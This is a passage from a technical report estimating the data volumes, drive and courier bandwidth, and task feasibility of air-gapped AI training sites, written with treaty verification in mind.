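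None of these failures requires a copy outside the site. Han and colleagues describe the permanent storage as remote, but they mean remote from the rack, so an air-gapped site can keep it in the next room. Sending out every checkpoint would also mean moving a lot of data. If DeepSeek had saved V4-Flash every 500 steps at 10 bytes per parameter, the run would have produced about 850 checkpoints totaling 2.4 PB, about 15,000 times the size of the finished model. Developers normally keep a few recent checkpoints, plus an occasional older one in case they need to go back further, and overwrite the rest.

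A developer worried about fire might still want backups elsewhere. For a model like Kimi K3, a weekly backup would be 28 TB, and ten of them would be about twice the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text corpus. Such a site would send out more data than it took in, so a verifier could not assume that most drives at a training site are incoming.

Compression would reduce that load somewhat. Peng and colleagues found that when training is going steadily, many of the 16-bit working weights do not change from one step to the next. In a small model, GPT-2 Medium, only 15 percent of them differed between steps 500 and 501. It is then enough to store one bit per parameter to mark whether it changed, plus the new value of those that did:

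1/8 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.425 bytes per parameter

That is just over a fifth of the usual two bytes, with no loss of accuracy. But checkpoints a week apart would have far fewer unchanged weights, and the working weights are only a small part of a checkpoint. Peng and colleagues halved the size of the optimizer state, but lost some precision.

### Fine-tuning updates

Once both ends have a copy of the same model, later improvements can be much smaller than the model. Training an existing model further on a narrower task is known as fine-tuning, and a popular way to do it cheaply is with a low-rank adapter. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. If a matrix *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapter consists of a matrix *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and a matrix *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the model uses

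W + BA

in place of *W*. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, often between 8 and 64. The adapter has *r*(*d* + *k*) parameters, while the original matrix has *dk*.

A rank-16 update to a square matrix with 7,168 rows, the width of Kimi K3's main layers, has 229,000 parameters, compared with 51 million in the full matrix. If a developer adapted four such matrices in each of the model's 93 layers, the whole update would have 85 million parameters and take up about 170 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, roughly 1/9,000 of the size of the released weights.

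An adapter for a mixture-of-experts model can be much larger if it covers the experts, which hold most of the model's parameters. Adapting all three matrices in every one of Kimi K3's experts at rank 16 would take 26 billion parameters, or 53 GB. That is 300 times larger than the first adapter but only about 3 percent of the size of the model.

An adapter is useless without the model it was trained on, and a low rank limits how much it can change that model. Applied Compute offers full-parameter training of Kimi K3, which normally produces another complete set of weights. An air-gapped site that post-trains models might therefore send out anything from a couple of hundred megabytes to 1.56 TB per version. The smallest updates would fit on a memory card, and a verifier who knew only how many bytes had left the site could not distinguish them from a batch of logs.

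## How fast drives, appliances and trucks move data

A site training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take in about 132 TB of text and send out less than 1 TB of weights. Moving data on drives includes the time to fill them, transport them and empty them, and for large drives, filling and emptying often take longer than the journey.

### Drives and tapes on sale in late 2026

A hard drive stores data magnetically on spinning disks. The largest model in Seagate's data sheet for its Exos range holds 32 TB, weighs 695 grams and reads or writes at up to 285 megabytes per second (MB/s). Larger drives exist but are harder to buy. In March, Seagate (2026) announced that it was shipping 44 TB drives in volume to two big cloud companies, with wider sale to follow. Western Digital started shipping a 40 TB drive over the summer, according to StorageReview's *WD Bets 8x Bandwidth Beats More Terabytes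 as 40TB UltraSMR Starts Shipping*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* that customers will start testing Seagate's 50 TB drives in 2027, but that most of the company's drives are sold out through 2028.

Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data as electric charge in memory chips, and they can now hold far more than hard drives. Kioxia's largest holds 245.76 TB and weighs at most 160 grams, about as much as a smartphone. Micron announced in May 2026 that it was shipping a 245 TB drive (*Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives*). Both drives store four bits in each memory cell by setting its charge to one of 16 levels. Setting the charge that precisely takes time, so the drives write much more slowly than they read. Manufacturers plan to release 512 TB models in 2027, according to Downing's *Enterprise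 SSD roadmaps examined* (2026).

Tape is the oldest of these media and is still widely used for archives. The current format, LTO-10, holds 40 TB per cartridge and runs at up to 400 MB/s, according to Fujifilm's *LTO Ultrium 10 (40 TB) Data Cartridge* (2026). Fujifilm also advertises 100 TB, but that figure assumes 2.5:1 compression, so a cartridge holds only 40 TB of data that is already compressed. IBM lists its 30 TB LTO-10 cartridge at 200 grams, and the 40 TB version should weigh about the same. LTO-10 cartridges work only in LTO-10 drives, so the sender and recipient each need one.

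In the table, the speeds for the Western Digital and 44 TB Seagate drives come from StorageReview, and those for Micron's SSD come from HotHardware. The last column is capacity divided by write speed.

| Medium | Capacity | Weight | Read (MB/s) | Write (MB/s) | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate Exos hard drive | 32 TB | 695 g | 285 | 285 | 31 hours |
| Western Digital hard drive | 40 TB | – | 250–275 | 250–275 | 40–44 hours |
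| Seagate Mozaic 4+ hard drive | 44 TB | – | about 300 | about 300 | 41 hours |
| Kioxia LC9 SSD | 245.76 TB | 160 g | 12,000 | 3,500 | 20 hours |
| Micron 6600 ION SSD | 245 TB | – | 13,000 | 3,000 | 23 hours |
| LTO-10 tape | 40 TB | about 200 g | 400 | 400 | 28 hours |

DeepSeek-V4's 132 TB would need five of the Exos drives, weighing 3.5 kilograms in total, or four tapes, weighing 800 grams in total. It would fill just over half of one Kioxia SSD.

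Drive sales don't help a verifier find loads of that size. By StorageReview's figures, Western Digital and Seagate together shipped 449 exabytes (449 million terabytes) of storage in the quarter that ended on July 3, enough for 3.4 million copies of the corpus.

Filling any medium in the table takes most of a day, and usually longer. Hard drives are taking longer to fill because their capacity keeps growing while their speed has hardly changed for years. StorageReview calculates that a 100 TB drive, which both makers plan, would take more than four days to read at today's speeds. Western Digital has demonstrated a drive with twice the usual speed and hopes to reach eight times by 2030.

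### Effective bandwidth

Network engineers measure a link by its bandwidth, the number of bits it carries per second. A shipment has an equivalent:

effective bandwidth = data ÷ (loading time + transit time + unloading time)

Leaving out loading and unloading time makes a shipment look much faster than it is. In 2009, a company in Durban raced a homing pigeon against its internet connection. The pigeon carried 4 gigabytes on a memory stick and covered the 97 kilometers in 68 minutes, a rate of 7.8 megabits per second. Copying the data off the stick took another hour, which lowered the overall rate to 4.2 megabits per second. The pigeon still won, since the connection had delivered only about 4 percent of the data by then.

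For a larger example, take twenty 30 TB hard drives that spend two days in transit. Drive makers count in bytes and network engineers in bits, so the first step is to multiply by eight:

20 × 30 TB = 600 TB = 4.8 × 10^15 bits

Two days is 172,800 seconds, so on transit time alone the shipment moves 28 gigabits per second (Gb/s). But Seagate rates its 30 TB drive at 275 MB/s, at which it takes a little over 30 hours to fill. With 31 hours for writing, 31 for reading and all twenty drives working in parallel, the trip takes 110 hours:

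4.8 × 10^15 bits ÷ 396,000 seconds ≈ 12 Gb/s

Even this estimate is optimistic, because Seagate's 275 MB/s is the speed at the outer edge of the disk, where more data passes under the head with each turn. Near the center, the speed is typically about half that. If the speed falls steadily from edge to center, the average is about three-quarters of the maximum, and a full drive takes about 40 hours to write and another 40 to read. The effective bandwidth is then about 10 Gb/s.

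The estimate also depends on running the drives in parallel. Twenty drives at full speed take in 5.5 gigabytes per second, and the storage at both ends has to sustain that rate. Applied Compute's shared storage could write about that fast when the company was saving Kimi K3 checkpoints, before its engineers sped it up. Copying one drive at a time would take 26 days at each end and reduce the effective bandwidth to 1 Gb/s.

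SSDs do better mainly because they save time at the receiving end. Three Kioxia drives could hold the same 600 TB and would weigh 480 grams instead of 14 kilograms. Writing 200 TB to each would take 16 hours and reading it back less than five, so the shipment would reach 19 Gb/s.

Spreading the data over more hard drives, without filling them, can also make the transfer faster. The 132 TB corpus takes 27 hours to write to five 30 TB drives and another 27 to read back. With twenty drives, each step takes less than seven hours.

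A sender that ships regularly can load one batch of drives while another is in transit. If a batch of twenty full drives left every 31 hours, the site would receive an average of 43 Gb/s once deliveries began, although each batch would still take 110 hours from start to finish. The sender would need several times as many drives, since most would be in transit or waiting to be emptied.

### Shipping compared with a network link

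The following times for 132 TB assume that the links run at full speed throughout and that the drives spend two days in transit:

| Method | Total time | Effective bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s link | 12 days | 1 Gb/s |
| 10 Gb/s link | 29 hours | 10 Gb/s |
| 100 Gb/s link | 2.9 hours | 100 Gb/s |
| Five 30 TB hard drives | 101 hours | 2.9 Gb/s |
| Twenty 30 TB hard drives, partly filled | 61 hours | 4.8 Gb/s |
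| One Kioxia SSD | 62 hours | 4.8 Gb/s |

For a corpus this size, the break-even point is therefore a link of about 5 Gb/s. A company with a 10 Gb/s connection would save more than a day by using it instead of shipping the data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that a single task in its DataSync program can use all of a 10 Gb/s link.

The break-even point depends on the distance and the amount of data. If the site is two hours away by car, the SSD delivers the corpus in under 16 hours, equivalent to 19 Gb/s. A larger shipment takes little longer than a small one because the sender can add drives, while a link takes twice as long to send twice as much. In the 110 hours that the full hard drives took, a 1 Gb/s link could send 50 TB, a 10 Gb/s link 500 TB and a 100 Gb/s link 5 PB. Anything larger than a link's amount would arrive sooner by road or air. To match the 100 Gb/s link,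 the sender would need 165 hard drives, weighing 115 kilograms, or 14 full SSDs, weighing a little over 2 kilograms.

Networks are faster than shipping for small loads. Kimi K3's released weights total 1.56 TB and would take three and a half hours to send over a 1 Gb/s link. Shipping them on an SSD with two days in transit would give an effective bandwidth of about 72 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections.

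An air-gapped site has no network link, so shipments only have to deliver the text before the training run needs it. A run that uses 132 TB in 60 days needs 2.2 TB a day, or 0.2 Gb/s on average. One SSD carried by courier delivers text more than 20 times as fast. The two-day wait for the finished weights is also short compared with the months spent training them.

### Shipping data for science

Researchers and engineers shipped data long before anyone trained large AI models. When Australia joined Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in 1983, the messages arrived at the University of Sydney on tapes sent from the United States. The SETI@home project, which searched radio signals for signs of alien civilizations, shipped its recordings on tape from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to Berkeley, California. By 2005 the computer scientist Jim Gray was mailing hard drives, and sometimes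 whole computers, to move large scientific datasets.

The best-known recent case is the Event Horizon Telescope, the group of radio observatories that made the first image of a black hole. Its astronomers get the resolution of a telescope nearly as wide as the Earth by recording the same object from several continents and aligning the recordings to within a tiny fraction of a second. The method needs the raw signal, so they can't average or summarize the data beforehand. In April 2017, eight telescopes, each recording at up to 32 Gb/s, collected about 5 PB over five nights. The drives weighed about half a ton, and freight planes took them to processing centers at MIT's Haystack Observatory in Massachusetts and the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Germany.

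One of the eight telescopes is at the South Pole, where planes cannot land during the winter, so its drives did not reach Haystack until December 13, eight months after the last night of observing. If they held an eighth of the data, about 625 TB, their effective bandwidth was 0.24 Gb/s, still slightly more than the 60-day training run would use. IceCube, a particle detector near the telescope, sends about 100 GB a day north by satellite. At that rate, 625 TB would take 17 years.

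Like an air-gapped training site, the astronomers could wait for their data, because the South Pole telescope could keep recording without a reply from Haystack.

### AWS's Snowball and Snowmobile

In 2015, AWS began lending a transfer appliance called Snowball to companies whose internet connections were too slow to move their archives into its data centers. A transfer appliance is a rugged storage device built to be loaded, shipped and unloaded. The original Snowball held 50 TB and weighed about 23 kilograms. According to AWS, the current version carries up to 210 TB per trip and copies data at up to 1.5 gigabytes per second.

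At that speed, a Snowball fills in 39 hours. If AWS empties it equally fast after two days in transit, the effective bandwidth is 3.7 Gb/s. But AWS warns that it may take up to four weeks to prepare a device, and shipping it to the customer takes another two days. Including that time, the rate drops to about 0.55 Gb/s. Customers with more data can use several devices at once, which AWS says moves 2 PB a month, an average of 6 Gb/s.

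In 2016, AWS introduced Snowmobile for the largest archives. It was a shipping container full of hard drives, carried on a truck. According to DCD, a data center trade publication, the container was 45 feet long and could hold 100 PB. The customer connected it to the building's network through cables with a combined speed of 1 terabit per second, and filling it took about 10 days. With two days on the road and 10 more to unload, the whole transfer would have averaged about 420 Gb/s.

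A Snowmobile drew about 350 kilowatts, and AWS offered a generator to customers who could not supply that much power. AWS tracked the container by GPS and could provide guards while it was parked and an escort vehicle on the road. A full container cost about $500,000 a month, before other charges. The satellite company DigitalGlobe used the service to move 100 PB of images.

The same 100 PB that once needed a truck would now fit on 407 of Kioxia's SSDs, weighing 65 kilograms in total. Kioxia expects the densest servers for these drives to hold 40 of them, or 9.8 PB, so eleven servers could hold the full 100 PB.

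AWS had stopped offering Snowmobile by March 2024. That November, it discontinued Snowcone, its smallest device, and three older Snowball models. Since November 7, 2025, only existing customers have been able to order Snowballs.

### Why AWS withdrew them

AWS explains that its customers had much faster network connections than before and strongly preferred to send data online. Some had moved tens of petabytes into its cloud over dedicated connections. An AWS spokesperson told DCD that Snowmobile customers had to arrange power, cooling, networking, parking and security for the truck, and that AWS now had cheaper options.

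None of these reasons applies to a site that deliberately has no network connection. Snowball's decline is evidence that most companies now have good links, but AWS still recommends the device to existing customers with limited bandwidth.

New customers who want to deliver data by hand can use a Data Transfer Terminal, a building where they plug in their own drives and upload the contents to AWS. AWS advertises that this cuts upload times from hours or days to minutes. That can be true only for modest amounts of data, because a terminal cannot receive data faster than the drives can read it. Uploading a full 30 TB hard drive would take more than a day, and even the Kioxia SSD would take three hours to deliver 132 TB.

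### Whether an air-gapped site could use them

Snowball works without a network connection at the customer's end. AWS designed it for ships, mines and other isolated places, and will also copy a customer's data from the cloud onto a device and ship it out. An air-gapped site could receive a training corpus this way, with an outside colleague supplying the unlock code, and could send its weights back on a Snowball too.

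But the other end of every trip has to be AWS, which doesn't sell the devices and lends them only for moving data into or out of one designated region of its cloud. A customer can't send a device directly from one private site to another, or order it in one region and return it in another, except within the European Union. So the corpus would have to be in AWS's cloud already, and the weights would end up there. A device also locks itself if it stays out for more than 360 days. The Data Transfer Terminal is even less useful, because it only moves data into the cloud and couldn't bring any to the site.

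That might suit a developer who already works on AWS. It would also create an unusually good chain of custody for a verifier with access to AWS's records. AWS knows which account ordered a device and where it went, and for imported data it logs the size, checksum and upload time of every file. A drive bought from a shop comes with none of this, although shipping it may still leave freight and customs records.

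The end of Snowball makes little difference to an air-gapped site. AWS mostly added a durable case, encryption, tracking and staff to unload it to what was otherwise a box of drives, and a developer that can build a training cluster can provide those itself.

### Errors, loss and theft

Copying hundreds of terabytes makes rare errors likely. Seagate rates its Exos drives at one unreadable sector, a block of at most a few kilobytes, per 10^15 bits read. At that rate, reading 132 TB would produce about one unreadable sector, and reading the 600 TB in the earlier example would produce about five.

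The harm from losing a 4-kilobyte sector depends on what it held. In plain text, the loss would be about 1,000 tokens out of 33 trillion, which no one would notice. In a compressed file, the loss could also make the text that follows unreadable. In Kimi K3's four-bit weights, it would wipe out roughly 8,000 parameters, and the program that loads the model might reject the file.

A drive reports an error when it can't read a sector, but data can also change without any error message. Engineers use checksums to catch these changes. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the bytes in a file, by a method that almost always gives a different result if even one bit has changed. The sender calculates one for each file before shipping, and the recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they differ, the sender has to replace only that file.

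The recipient's check adds almost no time, since the computer has to read every file anyway. A careful sender will also read the drives back before shipping them. In the example with twenty hard drives, this would add another 31 hours and reduce the effective bandwidth from 12 Gb/s to 9.5 Gb/s. With the Kioxia SSD, reading back the 132 TB corpus would take about three hours.

A second copy on separate drives protects against both bad sectors and broken drives, because the two copies are very unlikely to fail in the same place. For a text corpus, this takes one more SSD. AWS does not accept liability for data lost or corrupted during copying or transit, and tells customers to keep their originals until the data has safely arrived. If a package is lost, the sender can then ship another copy, and the only loss is time. If one shipment in a hundred went missing, a 110-hour delivery would take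 about an hour longer on average, not counting the time before someone noticed the loss.

Drives and tapes can survive some rough handling and bad weather. Seagate rates its hard drives for shocks of up to 200 times the force of gravity when switched off, while Kioxia's SSDs can withstand 1,000 even while running. IBM allows its tapes to travel at anything from −23 to 49 °C. SSDs, however, slowly lose the charge in their memory cells when they have no power. Kioxia specifies data retention of three months, which for drives of this kind normally applies near the end of their working life. That is ample for a courier trip, but eight months without power at the South Pole would have been a risk.

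Encryption protects the data if a shipment is stolen. Kioxia sells versions of its SSD that encrypt everything written to them, LTO-10 tape drives can do the same, and Snowball encrypts all data with keys that AWS never stores on the device. If the sender delivers the key separately, a thief gets only the hardware. An inspector who opened the package without the key would also be unable to tell a training corpus from a set of model weights or a hospital's backups.

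## Which tasks shipment can replace and which need a live link

Drives can deliver hundreds of terabytes, but they take hours or days to arrive. Whether they can replace a network for a given task therefore depends mostly on how long the site's chips can keep working between deliveries. If the chips work for a time *t* and then stand idle for a time *D* while the drives are on their way, the share of the time they spend working is

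t ÷ (t + D)

A site that needs a delivery after every 60 days of work and waits two days for it keeps its chips busy 97 percent of the time. That share falls to 0.03 percent if the site needs a delivery after every 12 seconds of work and waits 12 hours for it. Developers who know what the site will need next can avoid the wait by sending the load early.

The table applies this test to the main tasks of AI development, with sizes for a model like Kimi K3:

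| Task | Data per exchange | How long it can wait | Possible on drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at one site | 100 TB or more, mostly once | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Software updates | Up to a few TB | Usually days | Yes |
| Fault diagnosis | Logs, usually under 1 TB | Days, but chips may stand idle | Yes, with skilled staff on site |
| Reinforcement learning on stored tasks | Up to about 100 TB, mostly once | Days | Yes |
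| Reinforcement learning on the live web | Kilobytes or more per page | Seconds | No |
| Training across several sites, ordinary method | 5.6 TB | Seconds | No |
| Training across several sites, DiLoCo | 5.6 TB | Under an hour in published tests | Untested |
| Serving outside users | Kilobytes per reply | Seconds | No |
| Delivering the final weights | 1.56 TB | Days or weeks | Yes |

### Pretraining on a fixed corpus

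A 60-day run uses 2.2 TB of text a day, so a first drive holding 16 TB would keep the site training for a week until the second arrived.

Developers also know roughly what later training stages will need. According to Kimi, Moonshot pretrained K3 in four stages, increasing how much text the model could read at once from about 8,000 tokens to a million. An air-gapped site could receive the long documents for the last stage while still running the first.

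Before a large run, developers train small models to choose the settings and the data mixture, and they can do this work on networked computers elsewhere. Plans may still change during the run. New data would then take a few days to reach the site instead of a few hours, but training could continue on the old mixture in the meantime. Engineers who expect changes to be difficult can also prepare more thoroughly. The team that flew training data to Malaysia in 2025 spent weeks preparing before the trip.

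### Updates, faults and on-site staff

Software updates can usually wait for a shipment too, although small omissions cause long delays. An engineer with an internet connection can install a missing library in a minute, but one at an air-gapped site has to wait for the next delivery unless someone has already brought in a copy of the whole package collection.

Diagnosing a fault can take several rounds of questions. Suppose the only person who understands a problem works elsewhere, and solving it takes three rounds of shipping logs out and getting suggested fixes back. If each package takes two days to arrive, the answer takes 12 days. If 10,000 chips sit idle all that time, and each chip is worth $2 an hour, the delay costs nearly $6 million. It would be cheaper to fly the specialist in, and cheaper still to employ enough specialists at the site.

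Hiring staff for an isolated site may be difficult. Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, replied to such worries that most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights. Strict isolation would therefore affect only small groups. The same applies to an air-gapped training site, where the people who run and repair the cluster must work inside but those who write software and filter data can stay outside.

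Better software can make repairs less urgent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, simulates a cluster of 150,000 chips in which each chip fails once a year, so one fails every three and a half minutes. If every failure stops the whole run, the cluster does useful work 72 percent of the time. That rises to 88 percent if the training program can drop the affected machines and carry on, and to 98 percent if the cluster is divided into eight groups that train semi-independently. The simulated failure rate is deliberately high; in Meta's Llama 3 run, each chip caused an unexpected stop about once in six years. Still, the results suggest that a site could let broken machines wait for a technician or a spare part.

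### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts at problems. The model makes each attempt in an environment, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a working copy of some software. For coding tasks, developers typically use sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can edit files and run programs. When an attempt ends, a program runs tests to score it and deletes the sandbox.

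*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot trained K3 this way in 51 million sandboxes. A site can create any number of sandboxes offline from one stored copy of a task, so their number doesn't require a live link. Moonshot released its platform for managing sandboxes in July 2026 under a license that lets anyone copy it, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

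However, the whole loop has to run at one site, because the machines that generate the attempts need the new weights after each update. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot ran training and generation on the same machines and copied the full model across in under 30 seconds. Applied Compute made 50 updates to Kimi K3 in less than a day. If the attempts had come from a site a day's journey away, those updates would have taken at least 50 days. Shipping the attempts in large batches would save trips, but the model would then learn from the mistakes of a much older version of itself.

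Tasks that use the internet are difficult to replace with shipment. *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. A site can store a synthetic environment, but if the real environment is someone else's online service, the model needs a connection to it. A research task might take the model 50 searches, each depending on the results of the one before, and sending them one at a time by courier would take too long.

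A stored copy of the web can partly replace live access. A compressed monthly Common Crawl archive, at about 93 TB, would fit on a single large SSD along with a search index. A model could use it to practice finding and comparing pages, but not to book a flight, log in to an account or look up yesterday's news. Stored pages might be enough practice for a test like BrowseComp, in which models search for obscure facts online. No one appears to have published a comparison of models trained on the stored and live web.

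Programming seems to depend less on a live connection. The largest *K2-Horizon* model leads all other open models on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about software, in a strict mode without internet access. This result concerns using a finished model rather than training one, but a model can also practice offline any task it can complete offline.

Human graders have to work inside the site or receive the model's answers in batches. A batch of 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each is only 400 megabytes, so the main drawback of shipping it is the delay. Developers often need few rounds of human grading, because they can train a second model to predict the graders' scores and use those predictions during training.

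### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary synchronous training, each group of machines holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change, so all copies are identical when the next step begins. If the groups are at different sites, they have to send gradients between sites at every step. For a model of Kimi K3's size, one set of gradients in 16-bit numbers is 5.6 TB.

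With batches of 75 million tokens, a 33-trillion-token run takes 440,000 steps. If a courier carried the gradients at each step and needed half a day per trip, the run would last 600 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, for clusters with poor connections between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then works out how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point, and the sites average these movements:

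Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

Here θ_old denotes the weights every site started with, and θ_site the weights one site ended with. A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to compute new shared weights. It usually adds momentum, so movements in a consistent direction build up over several rounds. Each site starts its next *H* steps from the new weights but keeps its own optimizer state, so that state never has to be sent. Traffic falls by a factor of *H* because the sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of every step.

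*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that exchanges are usually hundreds of steps apart and cut traffic by up to 500-fold, with models of up to 10 billion parameters. It also notes that most studies had compared only how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks after fine-tuning. Google's team has since provided some of the missing comparisons. Its system divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one per step, so each piece is exchanged every 24 steps. With eight groups of machines, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The results also held for a 9-billion-parameter model, the largest the team tested.

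Longer intervals cost more, because the copies drift further apart and their average becomes a worse guide to what a single, tightly connected run would have done. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured this on a model of 178 million parameters with eight sites, or workers. They also tested IsoLoCo, their own variant, which evens out the averaged update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. The numbers below are prediction errors, so lower is better:

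| Steps between exchanges | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 2.881 | – |
| 30 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 2.907 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 2.944 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 2.991 |

These small differences matter. A model nearly three times as large, trained in the ordinary way on proportionally more text, reached 2.633, so exchanging only every 240 steps worsened the result by about half as much as the larger model improved it. IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo also shrank from 0.061 to 0.017 as the interval between exchanges grew, so it helps least at the long intervals a courier would require.

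More sites also make the result worse. When workers synchronized every 30 steps, DiLoCo with two workers matched ordinary training almost exactly, but with 128 workers its error was 16.5 percent higher. A few large sites would lose less than many small ones. This helps a verifier because small sites are the hardest to find. Horoi and colleagues note that larger models tolerate extra workers better, though they tested no models above a billion parameters.

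### One exchange a day by courier

The proposed SL5 security standard mentions sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media. The gap between that schedule and what researchers have tried depends on the number of training steps in a day. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes pretraining with batches of 50 million and 75 million tokens. A 60-day run on 33 trillion tokens processes 550 billion tokens a day, which takes 7,300 steps with the larger batch and 11,000 with the smaller one. A one-day interval is therefore 30 to 46 times longer than the longest interval in the table above, and at least 300 times longer than Google's.

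Larger batches would reduce the number of steps. The same paper found that models trained with Muon kept improving as the batch grew, while those trained with a common version of Adam did not. But to get down to 240 steps a day, the developer would need batches of 2.3 billion tokens, 30 times the larger of the two sizes.

A daily courier is closer to what has been tested when measured by exchanges instead of steps. The small model that Horoi and colleagues used trained for about 6,800 steps, so at 240-step intervals its workers exchanged weights only 28 times. A 60-day run with a daily courier would have 60 exchanges. The courier is within the tested range if the quality of the result depends mainly on the number of exchanges, but far outside it if quality depends on how many steps the copies train separately, as would be expected if they drift apart. Nobody seems to have published an experiment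 with gaps of thousands of steps on a large model, so a verifier should treat the method as unproven rather than impossible.

Driving would take much longer than loading the drives. A fast SSD can write 5.6 TB in 27 minutes and read it back in eight. Suppose each site sends its weights by car to a hub three hours away, and the hub averages them and sends back the result. The round trip takes a little over seven hours, and if the chips wait for it, they are idle 30 percent of the time.

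The sites could keep training instead, but the new weights would be about 2,200 steps out of date when they arrived. In Google's experiments, the sites trained for only two steps during an exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites earlier work in which training during an exchange did little harm as long as the overlap was short.

Couriers also get delayed. In standard DiLoCo, the exchange synchronizes the copies, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that missing one can make training unstable. Google's design handles missed exchanges better. Its central program averages whatever arrives in time, and a group that missed a round rejoins later with the current weights. In the simulations, however, failed groups usually returned after far fewer steps than a group would miss if its package were lost.

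The extreme case is to exchange weights only once. Developers already do this in model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models in a single step. Horoi and colleagues describe DiLoCo as the same operation repeated many times. Merging works when all the models started from the same pretrained model, but the merged model often does worse on each task than the model fine-tuned for that task.

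Moonshot's recipe for K3 suggests a better way to divide up post-training. According to Kimi, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions of the model, then trained one final model to imitate them all. Nothing indicates that Moonshot trained the specialists at separate sites, but the recipe would allow it. Each site would receive the same starting model and send back one set of weights. Nine sets in K3's four-bit format would total 14 TB, less than half the capacity of a large hard drive. Because this arrangement splits up only post-training, regulators enforcing a limit on pretraining would still have one large run to look for.

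### Serving users

Serving a model's replies to users requires a live link because shipping drives is too slow, however many are sent. A person chatting with a model expects a reply within seconds, and an AI agent may wait for hundreds of replies during one job. The link doesn't need much capacity, since a site generating a million tokens per second would send out only 4 megabytes per second, which a home fiber connection could carry.

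Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference for verification. Inspectors could limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can send out text but cannot exchange gradients fast enough to join a large training run. Shipments have high capacity but long delays. One drive carrying 5.6 TB a day averages about 0.5 Gb/s, and a limit on the cables would not affect it. So the proposal would also need some control over drives, at least if training with daily exchanges turns out to work.

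Some services don't need a quick reply. A customer could send a drive of documents for translation, or a list of mathematics problems, and get the results back a week later. An air-gapped site could sell that kind of work without connecting to a network.

For everything else, the developer can carry the weights to a second site that has a link. One drive can hold K3's weights, and the second site can then serve customers indefinitely without contacting the first. Usage records could go back by drive to help train the next version.

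Splitting the work between two sites also has a security advantage. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to ensure that attackers can't extract an AI system's weights through an internet connection. Outsiders can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The second site remains exposed to both dangers, but unfinished models and training data stay behind the air gap. A developer might therefore choose this arrangement even without a treaty.

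### Weights in isolated government networks

Governments already bring finished models into isolated networks. The best-documented case is Los Alamos. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado machine, which has about 3,500 Nvidia processors. The laboratory's statement does not describe the delivery, so the account of the briefcases rests on reporting by Keating, who visited the laboratory.

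According to Keating, the weights arrived three months before Venado moved onto a secure network. Researchers first used the model for ordinary science, but the move cut off some of their projects. That was a major reason for the laboratory's plan to install two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

Los Alamos also shows that serving a model requires a link to its users but not to the internet. Scientists reach the model from their desktop computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it shares Venado with two other laboratories, Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore in California, whose scientists presumably connect over a classified network that spans several states. If so, Venado is cut off from the internet but not strictly air-gapped, and an outside observer might still find the network's cable.

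A newer product includes training. In June 2026, the software company Palantir introduced a system that brings Nvidia's open Nemotron models into air-gapped government networks (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). Agencies will be able to train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The secret data is already inside those networks, so the original model is the main thing that has to be brought in. The launch shows that there is a market for such training, but not how well it works. Neither case involves pretraining, the task that a treaty would be most likely to limit.

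### A year of shipments for a model like Kimi K3

Moonshot has not published K3's token count, so this schedule borrows DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, or 132 TB of text. K3 also reads images, for which the schedule adds five billion small ones, or 125 TB. The model uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the rule of six operations per parameter, pretraining takes

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

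A site with 10,000 chips would need 60 days to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a reasonable rate for an H100. That total is about 20 times the limit in the proposed superintelligence treaty.

In the schedule, the site loads its data in month 1, pretrains in months 2 and 3, and post-trains in months 4 to 8. It then sends out the finished model, followed by two improved versions. The sizes of the software, log and post-training loads are rough guesses.

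| Month | Direction | Load | Trips | Total data | 30 TB hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | Text, images and first software load | 1 | 260 TB | 9 |
| 2–12 | In | Software updates | 11 | 1.1 TB | 11 |
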